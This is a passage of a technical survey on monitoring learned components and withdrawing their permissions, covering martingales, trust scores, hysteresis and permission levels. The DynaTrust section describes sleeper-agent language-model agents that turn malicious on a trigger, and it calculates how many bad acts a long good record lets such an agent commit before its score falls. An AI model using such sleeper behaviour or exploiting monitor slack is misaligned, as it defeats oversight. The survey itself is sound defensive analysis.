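A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. A *test martingale* can limit the chance of ever raising one. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each new observation before seeing it. The odds are fair as long as nothing has changed, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses. If the data change and the bets match the change, the money grows. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches a set amount, such as 100 dollars.

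With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair, so even if the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars, the average holding across all possible games is at most one dollar. At most one game in a hundred can therefore reach 100 dollars, because the gambler never goes into debt and any more would push the average above one dollar. In general, a threshold of c keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1/c.

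*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to robots. A neural network classifies data as new or old. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than chance, which is right half the time. Each correct answer multiplies the money by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so the bet is fair. Thirteen correct answers in a row are enough to bring the money above 100.

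Hindy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. They either imitated a failing sensor by adding noise to the images or moved the aircraft to an airport that was not in its training data. They compared the method with an established martingale method that uses distances between data points instead of a trained network. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm, over 100 trials.

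| Change | Learned monitor | Established method |
|---|---|---|
| Failing sensor | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |
| None | no alarms | no alarms |

The sensor result is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have been right nearly every time. With these payoffs, one right and one wrong answer together turn a dollar into about 79 cents. If the network is right less than 62% of the time, the money usually shrinks in the long run. The method can therefore miss a subtle change.

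The monitor can also indicate what kind of change has happened. Hindy and colleagues run one martingale on the camera images and another on the outputs, which are the aircraft's estimated distance from the centre line and its heading. They expect a failing sensor to change the images but not the distribution of the outputs, whereas a new airport changes both. A failing sensor needs replacing, while a new airport requires more training data. Each martingale can raise a false alarm in up to 1% of deployments, so the two together can do so in up to 2%.

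These delays may be optimistic, at least for the sensor. In the sensor run that the paper plots, the noise was present from the start, when the gambler still had the whole dollar. With fixed bets like these, the gambler's money usually dwindles while nothing is changing. After 100 observations without a change, it would typically have fallen to about six millionths of a dollar, and the network would need 44 correct answers in a row to raise an alarm instead of 13.

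One solution is to start a new gambler with a fresh dollar at every observation and add up what they all hold. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions on three data sets. A single gambler, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, needed between 116 and 190 observations to detect a harmful change. The version with new gamblers needed between 102 and 156, but its guarantee is weaker: false alarms will be at least 20,000 observations apart on average. The single gambler's stronger guarantee is worth the longer wait if an alarm switches a component off permanently. An occasional false alarm matters less if operators can check it and reset the monitor within minutes.

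### Harmful and harmless changes

An ordinary martingale raises an alarm for any change it can detect, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues try to limit alarms to harmful changes. In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, and the hospital's patients become younger on average. The training data included many young patients, and their risk is easier to predict, so no alarm is needed. But if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

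Their method uses two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the prediction errors:

1. The error martingale compares each new error with errors from an earlier set of cases. If nothing has changed, a new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.
2. When the input martingale detects a change, the method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. Errors on young patients, for example, are then compared mainly with earlier errors on young patients.
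3. If the new errors still look too large after this adjustment, the error martingale raises the alarm.

Together, the two martingales also roughly indicate what changed. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from anything in the earlier data. If only the error martingale detects one, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

In a test on medical expenses, the harmless change made the model's predicted ranges more reliable, and they contained the true value more often than the intended 90%. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. In a test with photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when about half the images were slightly too bright, but it did when 70% of them were severely altered.

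The method needs the right answer for every observation, so a hospital could run it only as fast as it confirms diagnoses. The weighting can also fail. Leong tried a similar step on four safety classifiers and found that it failed silently for three of them, because the software separated old data from new so perfectly that the weights became useless. Compressing the data first helped in the cases Leong checked. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication because the original proof lacked an assumption. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

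### Choosing a trigger for video streaming

An early comparison of triggers comes from video streaming. A video player downloads a film in pieces a few seconds long and picks the picture quality for each. The film stalls if the quality is too high, and the picture is needlessly poor if it is too low. The player Pensieve learned to make this choice by reinforcement learning. Its fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the quality based on how much video is waiting to play.

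Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on each of the others, which gave 30 mismatched combinations. Without a safeguard, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random.

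They compared three triggers for switching to Buffer-Based:

- **Novelty detection** checks whether recent download speeds resemble those in the training data. It switches after three unusual results in a row.
- **Disagreement about value** uses five networks that each estimate how well the rest of the film will go, and switches when their estimates diverge.
- **Disagreement about actions** uses five separately trained players, and switches when they favour different choices.

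A trigger can look safe just because it switches constantly. For a fair comparison, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three systems performed equally well when the training and test conditions matched. Under those conditions, each did better than Buffer-Based but worse than Pensieve alone, so false alarms reduced performance.

In the mismatched tests, all three triggers beat plain Pensieve on average. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement about value had the best single results, because it sometimes let Pensieve continue under unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle. Disagreement about actions did much worse, averaging below random choice, although its median was slightly better than the others'.

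Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five players had learned different but equally good ways to play. They would then disagree even under familiar conditions, so a threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms was too high to catch real problems. The novelty detection model also trained much faster, in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra player and about four hours for each value network.

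The study tested only one learned player on one film, and Rotman and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary. Its design also favours novelty detection. Pensieve usually failed when conditions were new, so a trigger that treated everything new as dangerous was usually right, but it would have been wrong more often if the tests had included more harmless changes.

### Looking for known weaknesses

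*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026), published six years later, also includes Pensieve but takes almost the opposite approach. Its system, REGUARD, searches in advance for conditions in which a controller fails and then watches for those, rather than for new conditions in general.

REGUARD searches for conditions where the controller has high *regret*, the gap between its performance and the best that an established method achieves under the same conditions. This excludes cases where the network is so bad that nothing would work. REGUARD then compares the controller with the established method step by step to find where the controller went wrong, and turns the result into simple rules. When a rule applies, it makes the controller a little more cautious or more aggressive, or removes some of its options. Otherwise the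 controller acts as usual.

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers: Pensieve; Sage, which decides how fast to send data over a network; and Park, which distributes jobs among servers. They found conditions in which each lost between 43% and 64% of the achievable performance. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of this gap. After three rounds of searching and writing rules, Sage's gap fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. The rules also slightly improved performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on the difficult cases often reduced it.

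Park shows why novelty detection would not have been enough. In one scenario, it sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. The rule that detects this combines four conditions: a small job, an uneven load, some backlog on one slow server and a lightly used fast server. Each condition is common in normal operation, so a monitor that checked each measurement separately would find nothing unusual, though the combination may be rarer.

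The rules cover only weaknesses that the search found, or similar ones. They helped in difficult conditions generated by other search methods, which suggests that they are not limited to the exact cases used to write them. But all the searches varied the same few quantities, such as bandwidth, delay and job size, so the rules could still miss other kinds of problems, such as a faulty sensor. A cautious operator could run a novelty detector alongside the rules, since it has at least some chance of noticing a change that nobody thought to test.

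### Safety classifiers under changing traffic

Leong tested stream monitoring on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models. Each classifier scores how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It calculates the share of each set that lies below each possible score, and raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares passes a threshold.

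Each test began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to one of five other kinds of prompt, such as reworded harmful prompts or known attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In 87% of 800 tests, the monitor detected the switch without raising a false alarm on a matching stream that never changed. Detection took about 40 prompts on average with the shorter window.

The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. For reworded prompts, the monitor raised an alarm after 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and after 70 with Llama Guard, a much larger one. For prompts with a computer-generated suffix designed to fool a classifier, it took 37 prompts with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard. An engineer therefore can't choose a monitor's settings from tests on a different classifier.

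The false alarm rate also varied by classifier, from 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams. Leong reduced it to 1% or less with a martingale method that runs 50 betting processes in parallel, but this method detected only 57% to 77% of the changes for the two larger classifiers. In a test on one classifier, more varied traffic, closer to what a real service receives, made the original monitor's false alarms 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated it.

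Leong states that the test behind the 87% figure measures detection of a change in scores, not a decline in accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not, so even a perfect classifier would have given the new prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. An operator who withdrew trust at every such alarm might switch off a classifier just as an attack began, while it was working correctly.

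### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

The main objection to detecting change as a way of ensuring safety is that a learned component can still work well after conditions change. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a standard exercise in which a small neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the movements looked very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. The network coped well with different masses and worse with stronger gravity, but a novelty detector would have raised an alarm in both cases.

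A monitor can instead predict whether the system is about to break a safety rule. It forecasts the system's next movements and calculates the smallest margin left, such as how close a balanced pole will come to its tilt limit of 12 degrees. It also puts a range around each forecast. If the true margin falls outside that range, the monitor widens the next one, and otherwise it narrows it slightly. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches a chosen target, such as 5%, however the conditions change.

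The guarantee applies only over a long period. With a target of 5% and a typical adjustment speed of 0.01, the guarantee after 1,000 steps is only that the share of misses is below about 15%. The misses may also all come just after a change, when the forecast matters most. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the position of the machine and of every obstacle without error. This excludes cases like the runway, where the component that supplies the position is the one that fails.

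Another option is to train a detector on examples of failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. Changing the colours altered the images just as clearly but caused no failures in 100 attempts. A detector that responded to every visible change would have stopped all of those attempts unnecessarily.

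Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Given one step from just before a failure and one from earlier, it ranked them correctly 97% of the time. They also measured how much the model's actions varied when the image changed slightly. This measure did no better than chance, which fits the poor result for disagreement about actions in video streaming, though the two methods differ. The 97% probably overstates the classifier's accuracy in new situations, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions. The figure fell to 69% when the camera shook and no part of the image was covered.

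Even the best version of this classifier gave 3.3 warnings per attempt on unaltered images. Some may have been justified, because the robot failed 43% of those attempts. But withdrawing permissions at every warning would interrupt almost every job, so a system has to combine warnings over time into a trust level before acting on them.

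## Setting the trust level with a fast and a slow memory

The simplest way to combine a monitor's readings into a trust level is to take a running average of them. An engineer must then choose how quickly old readings lose influence, and no single speed suits every kind of failure.

### Why one running average is not enough

Take a component whose decisions the system can check within a minute. Let x_t be the share of correct decisions in minute t, or any of the other readings that a monitor can supply. A common running average is

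m_t = m_{t−1} + a(x_t − m_{t−1})

Each minute, the average moves a fraction *a* of the way from its old value towards the new reading. The *fast memory* uses *a* = 0.2, so it mostly reflects the last few minutes. The *slow memory* uses *a* = 0.01, so it reflects the last few hours.

Suppose the share of correct decisions is normally 0.99 and the system withdraws trust when the average falls below 0.90. If the share suddenly drops to 0.80, the average t minutes later is 0.80 + 0.19(1 − a)^t. The table compares the two memories.

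| | Fast memory (a = 0.2) | Slow memory (a = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Share drops from 0.99 to 0.80 and stays there | Below 0.90 after 3 minutes | Below 0.90 after 64 minutes |
| Every decision is wrong for one minute, then all is normal | Falls to 0.79 | Falls to 0.98 |
| Random variation, compared with single readings | About one third | About one fourteenth |

The fast memory would withdraw trust after a single bad minute, and the slow one would leave a failing component in charge for an hour. A value in between, such as a = 0.05, keeps trust through the bad minute but takes 13 minutes to react to the lasting drop. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma in a learning system that has to judge whether its feedback is reliable. The system follows noise if its trust estimate changes too readily and misses real changes if the estimate changes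 too slowly.

A system can avoid the compromise by keeping both memories and comparing them. After the sudden drop, the fast memory falls faster than the slow one, and the gap between them is 0.036 after one minute and 0.065 after two. A rule that withdraws trust when the gap exceeds 0.05 therefore acts within two minutes.

The gap between the two memories stays too small to reveal a slow decline. Suppose the share of correct decisions falls by 0.0002 a minute, or a little over one percentage point an hour. The fast memory then lags the true value by 4 minutes and the slow one by 99, so the gap settles near 95 × 0.0002 = 0.019. A rule with a threshold of 0.05 never triggers, however bad the component becomes. With these settings, the rule misses any steady decline slower than about three percentage points an hour.

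A fixed floor solves this problem. If the system also withdraws trust whenever the fast memory is below 0.90, it acts after 450 minutes plus the lag of 4 minutes. A system needs both checks because the gap detects sudden changes and the floor detects slow ones.

Seven and a half hours is still a long time, but the slow memory can shorten it. If the component makes ten decisions a minute, the slow memory typically varies by only about 0.002 in either direction, so it can have its own floor much closer to normal, such as 0.97. It would fall below that floor after about three hours, when the component still gets 95% of its decisions right. The fast memory could not use this floor because it typically varies by 0.01 and would often dip below 0.97 by chance.

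Another weakness is that the gap can close even if the component hasn't recovered. If the share of correct decisions drops to 0.92 and stays there, the gap exceeds 0.05 after 7 minutes but is back below that level after 34 minutes, because the slow memory has also fallen toward 0.92. A system that took the closing gap as a sign of recovery would restore a component that was still making eight times as many errors as before the drop. The simplest protection is to freeze the slow memory when the alarm sounds, much as Leong froze the reference data for the safety classifiers.

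### Similar solutions elsewhere

Engineers who run large online services have the same problem with alerts. They set a reliability target, called a service level objective (SLO), and treat the failures it permits as a budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days, for example, permits 0.1% of requests to fail. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* repeats the recommendation in the company's reliability workbook to use two alerts, one for when a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour and one for when it uses 5% in six hours. With the 99.9% target, those limits are average failure rates of 1.44% over an hour and 0.6% over six hours. In a complete outage, the one-hour alert reaches its limit in under a minute.

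A more elaborate version adds a second, shorter window to each alert. According to Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, Google suggests making it one twelfth as long, or 5 minutes for the one-hour alert and 30 minutes for the six-hour alert. The alert sounds only while both windows are over the limit. The long window prevents an alarm over a brief burst of errors, and the short one stops the alarm soon after the problem ends.

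Both alerts compare the service with a fixed target, so they correspond to floors at two speeds and not to the gap. They still miss slow losses. A failure rate of 0.3% uses up the month's budget in ten days without setting off either alert, so a careful operator would add another alert with a window of several days.

*Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) trains two models on the same stream of data. The stable learner uses everything it has seen and makes the predictions. The reactive learner uses only a short recent window and serves as an indicator of change. Normally the stable learner is more accurate because it has more data. If the reactive learner starts to do better, the old data have become misleading, and the method replaces the stable learner. On two artificial problems and three real ones (scheduling meetings, predicting electricity prices and detecting malware),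 this method did as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory.

Comparing two learners works better than comparing two averages of one component's results when the task simply gets harder for a while. Both learners get worse, so the comparison doesn't trigger an alarm, whereas a single component's average would fall. However, someone has to train a second model continuously and supply it with correct answers.

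Some systems keep more than two memories. *TCHG* (2026), a method for predicting trust between members of a network, keeps one memory for who the members are, one for how they behave and one for the current context. Each fades at its own rate, so a long good record can't hide recent odd behaviour.

### Scores that include uncertainty

A component that was right once in two decisions and one that was right 100 times in 200 both have a success rate of 50%, but the second figure is much firmer. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, use this example to argue that a trust score needs a measure of certainty beside it. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is after r good outcomes and s bad ones. If all rates were equally plausible at the start, the estimate is

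(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

After 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one, the estimate is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 900 good and 100 bad, it is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A cautious system could set the trust level two standard deviations below the estimate, at 0.63 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Even a new component that never makes a mistake would then start with little authority and gain more as evidence accumulates.

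Without some way to forget, a long good record protects a component that has just started to fail. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which concerns machines that pool what their sensors detect, gives the exact size of this effect. If recent evidence has weight N and average B, adding old evidence with weight M and average H changes the score by

M/(N + M) × (H − B)

Suppose a component got half of its last 20 decisions right, but the system also remembers 80 older decisions, 98% of which were right. Counting the older decisions raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88, which hides most of the failure.

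The standard remedy is a *forgetting factor*, f. Before each new outcome, the system multiplies both r and s by 1 − f, then adds 1 to the one that matches the outcome. The total evidence therefore never exceeds 1/f outcomes, which is 100 if f = 0.01 and 5 if f = 0.2. Once the total reaches this limit, the share r/(r + s) follows the running-average formula above, with a = f. A Beta score with forgetting therefore needs a fast and a slow version for the same reason that a running average does. The Beta score also measures certainty, and the fast version (f = 0.2) can never be very certain because it rests on the equivalent of at most five outcomes.

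Wang and colleagues try to avoid choosing f by hand. Their method treats the component's past record as a forecast of its next results, and reduces the record's weight only when the forecast is wrong. This suits behaviour that changes abruptly. It would probably help less with a slow decline, because each hour's record is still a good forecast of the next hour.

An engineer also has to decide whether evidence fades with each new outcome or with time. If it fades only with new outcomes, a component that has been idle for a month resumes at its old trust level, although conditions may have changed. If it fades with time, r and s both shrink while the component is idle, so the estimate becomes less certain and a cautious system lets the component do less.

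### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Most designs make trust fall faster than it rises, because leaving authority with a failing component usually does more harm than restricting a sound one. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a set of simulated settings in which agents both cooperate and compete, gives bad behaviour three times the weight of good, while other designs give it a thousand times the weight.

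*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies an asymmetric Beta score to groups of language-model agents that write software together. It targets sleeper agents, which work normally until a trigger makes them act maliciously. Other agents review any instruction that looks suspicious. A safe result adds to the sender's good evidence, and an unsafe one adds a much larger amount to its bad evidence. If an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a copy with the same role but an empty memory.

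They tested this in four software frameworks with five language models, using five ordinary programming tasks for every malicious one. On average, the system stopped 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary tasks. Removing only the trust history lowered the share of attacks stopped by roughly 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the framework and model, and raised false alarms by about 2 to 8 points.

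A trust score can be slow to remove a bad agent. In one longer run, a sleeper agent mixed 20 attacks into 100 turns. Its score fell sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and it did not drop below 0.3 until turn 69. The system could still block individual instructions in the meantime, but the agent stayed in the group for 62 turns after the first sharp fall. The clean copy that replaced it scored about 0.95 almost immediately, on hardly any evidence. That score is reasonable if the fault was in the old agent's memory, but not if it was in the model, which the copy shares.

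A heavy penalty doesn't remove the protection that a long good record gives. The update formula of Li and colleagues doesn't discount old evidence. Suppose a bad outcome counts ten times as much as a good one, and an agent behaves well for 200 turns before it turns malicious. It can then commit 46 bad acts in a row with its score still above 0.3, and a longer good record would allow more. If the system also discounts its past evidence by 1% each turn, the score falls below 0.3 after at most 21 bad acts, however long the agent behaved well.

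In *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) instead created the asymmetry by varying how quickly the average responds. They rated the data from a network of 100 simulated devices while an attacker alternated between corrupting the data and pausing. An average over the whole history reacted too slowly to the attacks. An average that favoured recent readings reacted quickly, but it also let the attacker quickly regain a good score after each pause.

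Their solution uses a scale from −1 to 1 and changes the weight of a new reading according to the situation:

- **Good record, good reading.** The new reading gets a weight of 0.99.
- **Good record, bad reading.** The new reading gets a weight of 0.999, which they call the punishment factor, so one bad reading wipes out the good record.
- **Bad record, good reading.** The new reading gets a weight of only 0.001, the redemption factor.
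- **Bad record, bad reading.** The new reading again gets a weight of 0.001.

In a simulation with two attacks, each 50 time slots long, the score fell immediately and was still low after 200 slots of good behaviour. Salimitari and colleagues regard this as a success because the attacker never regained a good score. Such slow recovery would be a serious defect if noise had caused the bad readings.

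There is little direct evidence that lowering trust faster than raising it improves results. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Su and Li (2026) propose a trust value that falls faster than it rises and that slows a program's learning when its training becomes unstable. They disrupted training from 23 starting points and compared their method with ordinary training. Their method had the better final result in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. Differences this small would often arise by chance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the asymmetry from the effect of slowing learning at all.

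### Preventing rapid switching

A trust level that hovers around a threshold causes trouble even if it is accurate. If a component needs a score of 0.65 for a permission and its score alternates between 0.64 and 0.66, the system grants or withdraws the permission at every reading. Each switch may interrupt work, and people who watch the system soon stop paying attention.

*Hysteresis* prevents this by making the condition for restoring a permission stricter than the condition for revoking it. The system might withdraw the permission when the score falls below 0.65 and return it only when the score reaches 0.70. A score that wobbles by 0.01 then causes at most one switch. The gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the score's normal variation, which is another reason to measure that variation first.

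The system can also require several good readings in a row, which separates sound components from doubtful ones much better than a single reading does. The table shows the average number of readings a component needs to complete such a run, if readings are independent.

| Chance that a reading is good | One good reading | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
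| 50% | 2 | 14 | 62 |
| 20% | 5 | 155 | 3,905 |

Requiring three good readings delays the sound component by fewer than three readings, while the component whose readings are good only one time in five waits about 30 times as long as before. In practice good readings tend to cluster, so a doubtful component will meet the requirement more often than the table suggests.

### An experiment with six permission levels

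Shihab and colleagues combined these ideas in a rule called TRAP and measured how it behaves. Each interval, the rule calculates a readiness score from three signals between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Five boundaries, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into six permission levels, from 0 to 5. The rule then works through three cases in order:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the level drops at once to the one that the new score supports.
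2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the current level, the rule counts one good reading. After three in a row, the level rises by one.
3. Otherwise the level stays where it is, and the count returns to zero.

An agent that starts below level 5, the top level, can't reach it. Moving up from level 4 requires a score of 0.85, but the formula gives at most 0.80, even with perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk.

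The experiment used 100 simulated traces of 100 intervals each. Conditions were stable until interval 40, when trust and stability dropped and risk rose. Conditions began to recover at interval 60. Shihab and colleagues ran several rules on the same traces. The most useful comparison is with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row beyond a margin of 0.05 to lower the level as well as to raise it.

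After the sudden drop, TRAP lowered the level in the same interval on every trace, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP also began to raise the level again sooner, after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. This is surprising for a rule meant to restore authority cautiously. It probably happened because TRAP had often cut the level further, so the next boundary was lower and the recovering score reached it earlier. Both rules raised the level again on 99 traces. They took their first upward step at the same time on 65 of these, so the whole difference comes from the other 34.

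An earlier first step therefore does not necessarily mean a faster return to full authority, and it carries some risk. On average, 55.5% of TRAP's increases during recovery came while the trust signal was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

As expected, raising the margin from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed the first increase during recovery from 9.2 to 12.6 intervals, and requiring four good readings instead of two delayed it from 9.5 to 11.7. Varying the threshold for a sudden drop from 0.05 to 0.15 made no difference because the simulated drop was larger than 0.15.

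TRAP is also the rule mentioned earlier that misses slow declines. The table shows, for the same decline at four speeds, how many of the 20 intervals of poor conditions the agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
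| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline took 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP did slightly worse than a rule that does nothing. Only the first case of TRAP's rule can lower the level, and it depends only on how fast the score falls. The score fell by about 0.31 in total, or about 0.03 per interval over 10 intervals, and no single drop reached 0.10. TRAP therefore never lowered the level on any of these traces. It did worse than doing nothing because on a few of them it had raised the level shortly before the decline began.

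The figures in the TRAP column get smaller for longer declines, the opposite of what Shihab and colleagues had predicted. When the decline is slower, the score supports the old level for longer, which leaves less time for the agent's authority to be excessive. The smaller figures therefore don't indicate better protection.

The symmetric rule compares the score with the boundaries, so it reacts to both slow and sudden declines. It still leaves about 10 intervals of excess authority, because it moves down one level at a time, needs three readings for each step and stops within its margin. Of the two-memory method's gap and floor, TRAP has only something like the gap, and the symmetric rule has only the floor.

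Shihab and colleagues suggest combining an immediate cut after a sharp drop with a second trigger that depends on the level of the score, but they have not tested it. The combination would probably work in their simulation, since each part already works as intended there. It is much less certain how it would work on a real agent, because the trust, stability and risk signals were random numbers, no agent took part, and the six levels did not correspond to actual permissions. The measure of excess authority is also valid only if the readiness score correctly indicates how much authority an agent should have.

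### Different permissions in the same condition

Under rules of this kind, the trust level depends on what happened earlier, so two agents in exactly the same condition can have different permissions. An operator could easily overlook this side effect.

Shihab and colleagues tested this with 50 combinations of trust, stability and risk. For each one, they constructed different histories that ended at that combination. In one example the score was 0.536, which supports level 3. An agent that arrived with level 3 kept it, but one that arrived with level 0 stayed at 0. All 50 combinations showed a spread of three levels. The effect also appeared in ordinary simulated runs, where about half of the recurring conditions occurred at two or more levels.

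Part of that spread is temporary. An agent at level 0 with a score of 0.536 is far above the next boundary, so under the published rule it would rise to level 1 after three intervals and to level 2 after six. It would then stay at level 2, because rising to level 3 requires a score of 0.55. An agent at level 4 whose score had declined slowly to 0.536 would stay at level 4 indefinitely. The lasting spread is therefore across levels 2, 3 and 4.

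These differences have two causes, and only one is a fault. The agent at level 2 is just below the margin for level 3, which is expected because any rule with hysteresis has a range of scores in which the level depends on whether the score rose or fell into that range. The agent at level 4 has kept authority that its condition no longer supports, and a floor would remove that authority. Until a floor is added, an operator can't infer an agent's condition from its permission level and should record the current score beside it.

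### When caution punishes noise

The main objection to asymmetric rules is that they treat an isolated error as a sign of failure. Every component makes errors, so a rule that cuts trust sharply after each error and restores it slowly may keep a good component restricted most of the time.

Suppose a system uses the weights from Salimitari and colleagues, scores a good reading 0.8 and a bad one −0.5, and trusts the data while the average is above zero. A single bad reading lowers the average to about −0.5, and it then takes about 490 readings to rise above zero again. If 1% of readings are bad by chance, the next bad one arrives on average 100 readings after that. A source that is right 99% of the time would therefore be restricted about five-sixths of the time.

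Raising the redemption factor from 0.001 to 0.05 would shorten recovery to about 10 readings and reduce the restricted time to about 9%. But an attacker could then also regain trust after only about 10 good readings. Salimitari and colleagues acknowledge that noisy networks may need different weights. The right choice depends on whether bad readings are more likely to come from noise or from an attacker.

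Li and colleagues measured the effects of extreme caution by testing a version that isolated an agent after a single failed check. It stopped 94.8% of attacks, only 2.4 percentage points more than the version with a gradual trust score. But it wrongly flagged 15.3% of ordinary tasks instead of 2.2%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 84.9% to 66.5%. This is a poor trade-off for a group of programming agents, but it might be a good one for a system where a single successful attack could cause a disaster.

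Noise can trigger the two-memory rule too. With the settings used earlier, a gap of 0.05 opens if the share of correct decisions drops by about 26 percentage points for one minute. In a component that makes only ten decisions a minute, this would happen whenever three of them happened to be wrong. For such a component, the rule would need to require a wider gap or use a somewhat slower fast memory.

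Another way to limit the damage is to make the first response small. Tahmasbi and Jothimurugesan do this when deciding whether to replace a model that learns from a stream of data. Their detector is deliberately sensitive, but an alarm only starts a trial period, during which the method responds quickly to a real change and rejects most false alarms. A system that controls permissions could similarly lower the component's trust by one level at the first alarm and withdraw the rest only if the next few readings confirm the problem. A false alarm would then reduce the component's permissions for a few minutes. This is too slow where one more wrong action could do serious harm, so the system must then withdraw all permissions at the first alarm, even though some alarms will be false.

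## Withdrawing permissions while the system runs

A trust level has no effect until it changes what the component can do. Engineers therefore have to decide what each permission level allows and make sure that withdrawing a permission takes effect everywhere the component can act, including in work it has already started.

### From full authority to off

The table lists eight levels, each stricter than the one above it. Few systems need all of them.

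| Level | What the component may still do | What the level protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | Act on its own decisions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Log only | The same, while the system records its inputs and outputs in detail | Failures that nobody can explain afterwards | Storage and a little speed |
| Bounded outputs | Act within tighter limits, such as a lower top speed | Extreme decisions | Good decisions that fall outside the limits |
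| Advice | Make suggestions that a person or the conservative path can reject | Bad decisions, if whoever decides notices them | Time and attention |
| Isolation | Run on live inputs, with its output going only to a log | Bad advice and effects on other components | All the component's benefits, while it still uses computing power |
| Low priority and a small quota | Run in isolation on whatever computing power is left over | Slowing down useful work | Slower evidence of recovery |
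| Replacement | Nothing, and the conservative path does the job alone | Any side effect of running the component | All evidence of recovery |
| Shutdown | Nothing, and the job itself stops | A fallback that is also unsafe | The whole service |

Limiting a learned component to proposing actions for a person to approve is often a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), a company paper about add-on instructions and scripts for language-model agents, warns that busy operators who have to approve every irreversible action will approve them all without reading, so the approval step no longer protects anything.

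Metere also prefers a few fixed trust levels to a continuous score. An agent might argue its way up a continuous scale in small steps. An operator can audit a fixed level and withdraw it all at once. Fixed levels are also easier to test for any component, including a disk predictor that can't argue, because engineers can try each level before deployment.

Quotas are also useful for healthy components. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a management program on a Microsoft cloud server that is limited to 1% of the processor and 200 MB of memory. Such programs also run at a lower priority than customers' work. But a quota can make a component's decisions worse, because a program that has to wait for the processor may act on old data. A component that still has authority therefore needs a rule for late decisions as well as a quota.

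### Matching the response to the problem

The right level depends on what has gone wrong. Saxena and colleagues, whose disk guardrail appeared at the start, list six properties that an operating-system guardrail can check.

| Property | What the guardrail checks |
|---|---|
| P1. In-distribution inputs | The inputs still resemble the training data |
| P2. Robust decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs |
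| P3. Outputs within bounds | Every output is legal, such as a request for memory that the machine has |
| P4. Decision quality | Decisions are good enough, such as a cache policy that does better than removing items at random |
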